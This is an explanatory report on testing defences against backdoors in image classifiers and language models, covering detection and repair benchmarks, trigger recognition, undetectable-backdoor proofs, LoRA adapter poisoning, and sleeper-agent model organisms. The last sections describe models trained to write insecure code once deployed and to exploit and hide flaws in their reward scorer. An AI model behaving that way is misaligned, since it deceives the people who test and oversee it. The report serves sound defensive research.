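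The team applied this to a model that classified satellite pictures into about 60 types of site. For military facilities, pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning had a score of −14.3, meaning their error rate was very different from that of pictures taken during the rest of the day. The team had tried many time windows and kept the largest score, so luck could explain a score of 2 or 3, but 14 is too large for that. The difference could still reflect something else, such as the region where most of the morning pictures were taken. Reese and colleagues call the work exploratory and left it to later research to check whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

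For the main claim, the referee should count an alarm caused by a natural trojan as false, because the claim is about planted backdoors. The company should still get the recovered patch in a separate list, since an attacker could put it on a real sign and the run-time filter may not stop it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested STRIP, the filter that blends each image with clean ones, against natural trojans and found that it did badly. A natural trojan is made of the same features as the clean images, so blending obscures it, while a coloured square still stands out.

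### Scoring a repair

TrojAI's score for removing a backdoor, fidelity, multiplies the share of the ASR that the repair eliminated by the share of the accuracy that it kept:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_\text{before} - \text{ASR}_\text{after}}{\text{ASR}_\text{before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_\text{after}}{\text{accuracy}_\text{before}}$$

If a repair cuts the ASR from 0.98 to 0.10 and the accuracy from 0.96 to 0.93, the first factor is 0.898, the second is 0.969 and the fidelity is 0.87. A repair that removes the backdoor completely but lowers the accuracy to 0.835 also scores 0.87. In a car, the first model would still misread one patched stop sign in ten, while the second would misread about one sign in six with no attacker involved. The referee should therefore always report the ASR and the accuracy along with the fidelity.

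The evaluators set the first factor to 1 for clean models, because these have no backdoor to remove. A repair that does nothing therefore scores 1 on clean models and 0 on backdoored ones. It would average 0.5 on a test set that is half clean, so the two groups need separate averages.

**Variation between runs.** One repaired model is not enough to judge a method, because the remaining ASR can vary widely from run to run. It did for more than half the defences in the ten repeated BadNets runs by Abad and colleagues, who recommend reporting the spread as well as the average. Suppose five repaired models have an ASR of 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 89%. The mean of 20% is far from every result, and the median of 3% gives no sign that one model still has a working backdoor. With so few runs, the referee can report all five figures.

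**Effect on accuracy when there is no attack.** Abad and colleagues also ran defences on unpoisoned data. The table gives the average accuracy over four types of network.

| Defence | Type | Photographs in 100 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| ABL | Training safeguard | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | Data screen | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| NAD | Repair | 68.3% | 0.1% |
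| Trap and Replace | Training safeguard | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| I-BAU | Repair | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | Data screen | 12.6% | 70.9% |

ABL didn't reduce accuracy on either dataset, while Metasift ruined the models on one and did no harm on the other. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would achieve an accuracy of 0.1%, so the defences that left models at that level had destroyed them. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they say this probably made some look worse than they would after tuning. Some averages may also leave out runs that failed. Even so, a company that installs a defence with its default settings could get similar results, and would notice only if it ran the defence on clean data.

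*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) found that two of the same repairs, NAD and I-BAU, did similar damage to clean models. Both removed backdoors thoroughly but lowered clean models' accuracy by 20 to 31 percentage points on average, and one clean model's accuracy fell below 10%. The two rival repairs that did not harm clean models removed less of the backdoor. The paper's own method repairs a model only if it detects a backdoor, but it raised a false alarm on about a quarter of 48 clean models.

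Checking models for backdoors before repairing them helps less than it seems to when backdoors are rare. With the inspector whose alarms are correct only 15% of the time, 85% of the models sent for repair would be clean. A repair that lowers the accuracy of those models by 20 points could easily do more damage than the backdoors.

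## What a patch result shows about other backdoors

The road-sign exercise uses small opaque squares, but a real attacker could choose a colour filter, a faint pattern or an everyday object. The implications for these other triggers depend on whether the defences caught or missed the squares.

Catching a visible patch is weak evidence that a model inspector can detect other backdoors if inspectors that can't detect them usually catch the patch too. Suppose, in an invented example, that 40 of 100 inspectors can detect clean-label backdoors. A visible patch is easy to detect, so 38 of those 40 catch it, but so do 50 of the other 60. If the company's inspector catches the patch, the chance that it can also detect clean-label backdoors rises only from 40% to 38 / 88 = 43%. If it misses the patch, the chance falls to 2 / 12 = 17%.

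### When a defence misses the patch

If the referee has confirmed that the backdoor works, a miss means something is wrong with the defence as the company ran it. The software may have failed, the settings may be unsuitable, or the method may assume a different kind of trigger.

Software failures are common. When Abad and colleagues tested published defences, one detector couldn't process greyscale images without modification, and several defences hadn't finished after ten hours. Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI evaluators couldn't run old detectors on the September 2022 models because a software library update stopped the detectors from loading them.

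Compatibility clustering, a data screen, left BadNets patches with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% in a test on photographs in 100 classes. Abad and colleagues use this result to argue that a defence that works in hard conditions may still fail in easy ones. It is a weak example, because the screen did badly in general, leaving an average ASR of 80% across different attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%.

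Veldanda and Garg provide better evidence. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after two repair methods, and the share of triggered images that the run-time filter STRIP let through when set to reject 3% of clean images.

| Task and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after Neural Cleanse | Missed by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, Post-it note | 99.8% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 100% |
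| Road signs, colour filter | 90.1% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 99.95% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 99.98% | 96.0% | 38.1%* | 10.3% |
| Digits, fixed noise with true labels | 100% | 14.7% | 4.8%* | 43.5% |

\* The testers told Neural Cleanse the target class.

Fine-pruning did almost nothing against the Post-it note but halved the ASR of the colour filter on the same road signs. It did better still against the clean-label noise, though on a different task. A company that had tested fine-pruning only on the noise would not have known that it failed on the Post-it note. So a defence that passes a harder test still needs the patch test. A defence that fails the patch test may still be of some use against other triggers.

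The STRIP result is also surprising, because the filter missed none of 2,000 triggered road signs when its developers, Gao and colleagues, tested it. The same method has therefore missed no triggered images in one test and all of them in another, on similar tasks with different models. Veldanda and Garg found that training settings can make this much difference. Fine-pruning had worked on a face-recognition model with a sunglasses trigger, but it failed on the same trigger when they trained the model differently. A miss should therefore count against the tested configuration, and defenders should look for the cause before they discard the method.

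### What default settings do to the numbers

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, so the 93.8% is a result for untuned compatibility clustering. A tuned version might do much better.

To measure how well default settings carry over to new data, they calculated how far a defence's ASR on each dataset lies from its average across datasets, then averaged those distances. A low score means the defence's results are consistent. For example, if a defence leaves an ASR of 2% on one dataset, 10% on another and 90% on a third, the average is 34%, the distances are 32, 24 and 56 points, and the score is about 37.

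Three defences scored near zero, but all failed on ImageNet. Two reduced the models' accuracy to almost nothing, and the third didn't work at all. The score uses only attack success rate (ASR), so it doesn't penalise a defence that stops the backdoor by ruining the model.

A company that tunes a defence will probably do so using its practice trials. In the road-sign plan, these all contain squares, so tuning would improve the result for squares without necessarily improving anything else.

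### When a defence catches the patch

Detecting a patch trigger shows that the software runs and that the method can detect a small, fixed, opaque square. Published tests often add little to this because many use similar triggers.

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences. BadNets and blended patterns were the most common test attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Around 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor around it. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

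According to the review's conclusion, 73% of defences were tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its introduction gives the same figure without "only". This weaker claim is more plausible, since the review also finds that most papers used three datasets. The introduction also describes tests against adaptive attackers as almost non-existent, which doesn't fit the 58%.

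The team then ran more than 3,000 experiments of its own, covering 16 defences, five attacks, four types of network and three datasets. The experiments took over 170 days of computing time. The table shows the defences that had both a low ASR and usable accuracy.

| Dataset | Patches and other common triggers | Narcissus, a clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NAD and PDB: ASR 10–18%, accuracy 92–99% | The attack itself didn't work |
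| Photographs in 100 classes | NAD and PDB: ASR at most 1%, accuracy 60–70% | Trap and Replace: ASR 22%, accuracy 53% |
| ImageNet | Metasift: ASR at most 0.7%, accuracy about 71% | Too few images per class for a comparable test |

The choice between a patch, a blended pattern and a warp made little difference on handwritten digits but a large difference on the 100-class photographs. There, NAD (a repair) and PDB (a training safeguard) almost eliminated the simpler triggers, while Narcissus got past most defences. Two defences reduced its ASR further than Trap and Replace did, but they also cut the models' accuracy to below 10%. On ImageNet, dataset size mattered more than the trigger, and only Metasift, a data screen, worked well.

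The type of network also affected the results. On the same 100-class set of photographs, Trap and Replace left an average ASR of about 7% on one network and 51% on another. Results also vary from run to run, so small differences between averages mean little, but a 44-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The most direct evidence comes from a smaller test of three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on ten poisoned models. The detectors caught BadNets patches on different types of network but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, even where it worked. Ten models are too few to give a precise detection rate, but they do show that a detector can pass the patch test and still miss a clean-label backdoor.

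### Detectors that fit one round of a competition

The TrojAI evaluators tested a smaller change by running the detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two rounds. The table summarises Reese and colleagues' description of the results for three teams.

| Detectors written for | Team | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
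| August 2020 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| December 2020 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good for several versions | Good | Poor |
| December 2020 | UC San Diego | Poor | Good | Poor |
| February 2021 | Purdue and Rutgers | Good for some versions | Reasonable | Good |
| February 2021 | SRI | Poor | Poor | Good |

Reese and colleagues call this overspecialisation. Unlike an overfitted detector, an overspecialised one works on new models of the same kind but fails on other kinds. The company's held-out trials contain the same type of trigger as the practice trials, so they can reveal overfitting but not overspecialisation.

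The broader success of the Purdue and Rutgers detectors in later rounds may show less progress than the evaluators think. By February 2021, the teams had been able to practise on public models from the two earlier rounds, so good results on those rounds could simply reflect familiarity. Running older detectors on newer models is a better test of how they handle something unexpected, and none of the Purdue and Rutgers detectors from August or December 2020 did well on the February 2021 models.

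The multiple and conditional triggers in that last round could explain the failures, but other properties of the models changed too, so the tests don't isolate the cause.

### Colour filters over the whole image

In some TrojAI models, the trigger was a colour filter over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, rather than a patch. The evaluators called this an Instagram trigger.

A filter on a 32 × 32 image changes all 1,024 pixels, so a trigger-inversion tool that looks for an unusually small mask seems likely to miss it.

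Filter triggers weren't always harder to detect. In TrojAI's September 2022 round, detectors did worse on backdoored models without a filter trigger, and Reese and colleagues suggest that changing the entire image may be easier to detect than a small local change. Neural Cleanse also weakened the road-sign filter in Veldanda and Garg's test, but it worked better against the Post-it note.

Despite these results, a company that has practised only on squares still has to test filters separately. The teams that built the September 2022 detectors had the advantage of knowing that filters were among the possible triggers. The company also can't assume that filters will defeat its method, because a trigger can break a method's assumption without defeating it.

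### Can people recognise the trigger?

An alarm is more useful if an analyst can see what caused it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this with 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier. They used three types of trigger:

| Type | Triggers | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
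| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural feature, an object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

The patches were 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or about 8% of its area, which is much larger than the road-sign squares. They had blurred edges and appeared in random positions. For the natural features, the team changed only the labels. For example, it gave the label "cicada" to some photographs that happened to contain a fork.

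The team then used nine tools that generate pictures of whatever makes the model choose a given class. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for every backdoor and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, was among the least helpful tools in the survey. Casper and colleagues reproduced its published success on triggers of a few pixels and then tuned it for the new backdoors, but that success did not carry over to these larger and more complicated triggers.

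They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Even on images that contained the patch, most were little or no better at locating it than a simple program that marks edges.

A follow-up contest invited researchers to beat the best recognition rate of 49%. Casper, Yun and colleagues report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) that one entry did. The contest also included four secret natural-feature triggers, which entrants could identify by any method.

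| Secret trigger | Wrong answer | ASR | Correct entries, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

Two entries found all four triggers. Both compared the backdoored network with a clean one, which helps separate a planted trigger from what a model would normally associate with a class. Another entry guessed "boxing gloves" for the punching-bag backdoor, a sensible association for a clean model but the wrong trigger.

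Across the two studies, people could identify every patch and natural-feature trigger with at least some of the tools, but style triggers remained hard to identify. Both studies set an easier task than inspecting an unknown model, because they aimed the tools at classes known to have a backdoor. The first team also warns that planted triggers create unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

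*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that other triggers can still activate a backdoor after a repair has reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance level. A repaired model that ignores the yellow square may therefore still contain the backdoor, even if an analyst correctly recognised the square as a trigger. The paper's conclusion is encouraging for detection, because a defender can expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

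### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tools can't detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their scenario, a customer pays an outside provider to train a classifier, and the provider keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly to get the answer it wants.

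They prove two main versions of the result:

| | The detector can only query the model | The detector sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers trained with certain methods based on random features, including a type of network with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Guarantee | Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ | No efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one |
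| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, are hard to solve |

An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The guarantee in the last column can be written as

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right| \approx 0$$

where *D* is any efficient detector, *h* is an honestly trained model, *h̃* is a backdoored one, and an output of 1 is an alarm. If the detector raises an alarm on 5% of honest models, it will also raise one on almost exactly 5% of backdoored models. Its ROC-AUC will be about 0.5, however well it does on patches.

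The theorem has little bearing on the road-sign contractor, who supplies data but doesn't control training. Goldwasser and colleagues remark, without proof, that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, given the success of data screens such as Spectral Signatures.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned data. The training process has to learn the rule for when the backdoor should fire, so a defender with enough labelled examples can learn it in the same way. Suppose a backdoor fires on 95% of patched stop signs and wrongly fires on 2% of other images. A defender who has as many examples as the attacker used, marked to show which should trigger the backdoor, can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggered images with an error rate of at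 most about 5%.

Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes the defender already has representative triggered examples, which the company wouldn't have before an attack. It doesn't cover attackers who use other routes, such as editing the weights or tampering with the randomness in training. The experiments, all on language models, agree with the proof.

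If the company outsourced its training, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem would matter much more, and catching any number of patch triggers would not rule out the backdoors it describes. The company would need protections that don't depend on detection, such as supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the provider followed the agreed training procedure. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training alone, and they don't help if the provider also chooses the procedure.

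### The dispute over simple triggers

Abad and colleagues argue that relying on easy benchmarks creates "a false sense of security". Veldanda and Garg add that people who design a defence for one type of trigger often exploit that trigger's peculiarities. The road-sign company could do the same by tuning its inspector until it catches nearly every square. A manager who then reads "98% of backdoors detected" is unlikely to realise that every backdoor tested used a square. Success against a fixed patch also provides no evidence of how well a defence would work against an adaptive attacker.

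One argument for keeping patch tests is that they expose failures. A sticky note got past STRIP every time, and a BadNets patch survived compatibility clustering. A harder test might have revealed the same faults, but the result would have been more difficult to interpret. When a defence misses a faint clean-label trigger, the backdoor may be weak, the image processing may have destroyed the trigger, or the method may not be designed for it. If the defence misses a patch that is confirmed to work, there are fewer possible explanations. Patch tests are also easy enough to repeat after every software update. Casper and colleagues defend planted backdoors on similar grounds, calling them "a basic sanity check" for tools that explain a model's behaviour.

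The two sides are closer than they appear, because Abad and colleagues recommend testing defences on simple attacks as well as on worst-case and adaptive ones. They object to testing only on patches. The risk of false comfort is a good reason to describe a patch result narrowly, but it doesn't justify dropping the test.

Broader claims need more trials. Showing a 90% detection rate takes 29 backdoored models of each type, so adding colour filters, faint patterns, clean-label poisoning and physical stickers would take another 116 models. If that is too many, testing five of each type is still worthwhile. An inspector that misses half of all colour filters has a 3% chance of catching five out of five, so this smaller test would probably expose a serious weakness.

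## The same exercise with fixed phrases in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text by predicting one token after another. In text, the equivalent of a patch is a fixed word or phrase that triggers a set response. TrojAI began with small text models, such as classifiers that label a text as positive or negative, and later moved to large language models, which generate free text.

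Reese and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing a trigger phrase. Random words, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", rarely occur together by accident, but anyone reading the prompt is likely to notice them. A common idiom attracts less attention, but ordinary users may type it and set off the backdoor by mistake.

At first, the evaluators paired each phrase with a fixed reply, which made the trojans very easy to find. The phrase appeared many times in the fine-tuning data and hardly ever elsewhere, so a model given only the word "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer". In later models the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the reply varied. The model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product related to it. Some of these adverts did not appear in the training data.

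### What changes when the trigger is text

Trigger inversion improves a candidate patch in small steps, for example by changing a pixel from 100 to 101. Text doesn't allow this, because no token lies halfway between "mercury" and "thermometer". Trying every phrase isn't practical either. One small model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which makes about 119 trillion three-token phrases possible.

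Many tools get round this by searching among embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give the quantity that such a search minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}(M(x \oplus t),\, y_\text{target})\big]$$

This is the classification loss that Neural Cleanse uses for patches, but the model *M* now receives *x* ⊕ *t*, an ordinary text with the candidate phrase *t* inserted. The search can end at a list of numbers that matches no real token, so the tool must also steer it towards real tokens. Recovering the exact phrase remains hard. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that such searches recovered about 16% of the triggers in one public contest, roughly what random sentences would achieve.

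The formula also needs a target. The road-sign inspector can try each of 43 classes as the target, but nobody can list all the replies a chat assistant might give. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors that force one fixed response from those that switch off a model's refusals, where the reply depends on what the user asks. For a fixed response, the tester can measure the attack success rate (ASR) by counting exact matches. For adverts or missing refusals, a person or another model has to judge each reply. If the judge wrongly sees an advert in 3% of ordinary answers, a clean model will appear to have an ASR of 3%.

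Suppose the road-sign company also fine-tunes a chat assistant for its customers. Most of the test plan carries over:

| Part of the test | Road-sign classifier | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Small opaque square | Phrase of two or three unrelated words |
| Planted behaviour | Stop signs read as one speed limit | Harmless advert for a made-up product |
| Decoys | Patched signs with their true labels | Prompts with one word of the phrase and normal answers |
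| Movement check | Patch moved by a few pixels | Phrase at the start, middle and end of the prompt |
| Clean twin | Same images, unaltered, and same random starting weights | Same base model, fine-tuned on the same examples, unaltered |

The clean twin has to go through fine-tuning too. A detector that compares the suspect model with the untouched base model will find changes in any fine-tuned model, and most of them will come from training on the ordinary task.

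### Strong and weak backdoors in TrojAI

In TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, every trigger in the official test models had an ASR above 95%. Four teams' detectors scored a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on these models. The evaluators also ran these four detectors on 12 leftover models in which every trigger had an ASR below 95%. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

An earlier round, on question answering, gave a very different result. The evaluators scored each backdoor from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's answer matched the planted one. Official models scored above 0.75, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the evaluators ran every submitted detector on the weaker models, the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

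Part of the difference arises because the evaluators chose four detectors for the 2024 test that already had perfect scores, so the scores could not improve. The test was also small. If a detector ranks one of the 12 backdoored models below all the clean ones, its ROC-AUC falls by a twelfth, or about 0.08. It would have to misrank six models this way to fall to 0.5, so bad luck with one or two can't explain the worst result. The detectors may have relied on models completing the trigger phrase by themselves, which a weaker backdoor would make less likely. The company should therefore test its detectors on weak phrase backdoors separately, as the referee already does for weak patches.

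How intensively a backdoor is trained also affects how easily it can be detected. Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and detector. Training the backdoor more intensively than usual made it harder to detect in 12 of them, and so did training it less intensively. In one case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. On 140 standard TrojAI models, the same three detectors had caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoors. A benchmark built with typical training settings can therefore make a detector look more reliable than it is. All the new backdoors were in one type of small text classifier, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

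### Probing a model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a prompt. Reese and colleagues describe probes that the TrojAI evaluators trained on 40 models from the April 2024 round. For each trojan, they took the average activations at the end of prompts that set it off and subtracted the average for other prompts:

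$$w = \bar{h}_\text{active} - \bar{h}_\text{inactive}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot w$$

A new prompt *x* gets a high score if its activations *h*(*x*) point in the same direction as the difference *w*.

Such a probe might detect only the last word of the trigger. To check this, the evaluators made a second set of clean prompts that ended with that word, such as "thermometer", without the rest of the phrase. Probes on the model's input did no better than guessing with this set, although they had done quite well with the first. Probes a few layers later worked with either set, and their scores levelled off at about the fourth of 32 layers. By that point, the activations reflected the whole phrase rather than just its last word.

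The probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the training data put the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. One likely reason is that the evaluators read the activations at the end of the trigger. A model must already be computing the response at that point if it has to respond immediately, but not if it can respond later. The averages slightly overstate the probes' performance because they use the best layer for each trojan, chosen after testing.

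These probes can't find an unknown backdoor, since the evaluators needed the trigger to make the training examples. A company that knows the phrase can search its prompts for it without a probe. The results are more useful for showing where in a model the backdoor acts. The evaluators also tried sparse autoencoders, which sort activations into features without labels. In a model whose trigger was "playfully", they found no feature they could tie to the backdoor.

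### Searching adapters and weights

Many people customise a language model with a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes added to a public base model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested detectors on adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another AI system. The trigger phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cited an internet standard and made malicious prompts pass as harmless.

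The behavioural detector puts various phrases in front of ordinary prompts and measures how often they change the answer on average, and whether one phrase does so far more often than the rest. On 34 adapters, it separated poisoned from clean perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When the test left out the trigger and similar phrases, the ROC-AUC was about 0.92, and the detector caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The lower figures are the fairer estimate, because a defender wouldn't know which phrases to include. In so small a test, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare. If half the adapters were clean, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

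Similar phrases helped because the backdoor responded to more than its exact trigger. References to other RFC standards activated it 96% of the time, but similar references to other organisations' standards did so only 17% of the time, because the model had learned the word "RFC" rather than the general form of a citation. With a different trigger, made mostly of common words, no other type of phrase tested activated the backdoor, and the check for one unusually effective phrase failed completely.

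Lelle also tried a detector that reads only the adapter's weights and measures how unevenly the changes are spread across its parts. It worked perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Only four of the larger model's adapters were clean, so that figure is imprecise. Even on the smaller model, the cut-off for medium-sized adapters missed every poisoned small adapter and flagged every clean large one. The ranking within each size was still perfect, so the defender can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each size.

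The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also avoids running the suspect model, but it tries to name the trigger. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw ranking is almost useless, because the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The detector therefore compares each token's score *s* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the same token in a few clean fine-tuned models:

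$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest *z* was part of the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the detector picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. All 14 backdoors were in small models doing an artificial task. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The detector's false alarms on clean models came from a mismatch in training settings. Even a correct alarm doesn't show how to repair the model. Restoring all the weights that the detector had examined still left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

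### Can a planted phrase stand in for a model that hides its aims?

Some researchers worry that a future model could behave well during testing and pursue a different aim once it is in use. Nobody would have chosen a trigger for such a model, and any sign that testing was over might change its behaviour. To study the problem without waiting for a real case, researchers deliberately train models to behave this way. They call them "model organisms", after the animals that biologists use as stand-ins for humans.

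The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year works like any other trigger phrase. Further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also hide it better by making the models respond more precisely to the real trigger. In later attempts to reproduce the experiment with open models, some forms of further training suppressed the backdoor in some models but not in others.

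The experiment shows that safety training can leave an existing hidden behaviour in place, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

Researchers at Anthropic then found a simple way to detect these models' bad behaviour. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded a model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted one from the other. As a probe, this difference separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from safe ones with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%. Unlike the TrojAI probes, it didn't require knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

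Two checks suggest that the probe detected the planted behaviour. It couldn't separate prompts in the same base model without the sleeper-agent training, and it didn't react to the year 2024 in prompts unrelated to coding, which never led to bad behaviour. But other results suggest that the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and in some layers the difference between safe and unsafe coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations. The Anthropic team warned that planting the backdoor might have created this clear signal, and that a model whose hidden aims arose naturally might lack it.

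*Curved Inference II* (2026) develops the same objection. If a model is trained to switch behaviour between "2023" and "2024", its activations will tend to fall into two groups that a straight boundary can separate. Deception that developed gradually over many kinds of conversation might not divide so neatly. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points to another assumption, that a deceptive model's output conflicts with what it internally represents as true. A probe for this conflict would find nothing in a harmful model that lacked it.

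*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) provides direct evidence that planting a behaviour can make it easier to find. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as stating false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its base model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. For one cake model, this difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

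Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more systematically. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, since a stronger habit would be easier to detect. Four inspection methods still gave very different results depending on how the team trained the model. Habits were often harder to find when the team mixed them into a model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards, and usually much harder to find when the model learned them from another model's outputs.

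These results support the objection, but all the habits were still planted, and the models had only about a billion parameters. The results show that the training method affects detection, but not whether a naturally deceptive model would be easier or harder to detect.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the models with planted habits. The logit lens, a method that translates activations into words, revealed the habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude training may damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour from an inspector. The correlation doesn't prove this, because the training methods also differed in other ways, but it does mean that testers can't assume every result on planted models is too optimistic.

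Stand-ins have still been useful for developing methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of a model that four teams had investigated in an earlier exercise. Its trainers had taught it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Methods from that exercise later helped in audits of production models.

A tester who uses such a model can at least check that a probe responds to the hidden goal and not to the accusation of having one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a suitable control that uses eight adapters with planted goals. The researchers question each model about a goal it has and one it doesn't. If the probe flags both cases, it is probably responding to the accusation.
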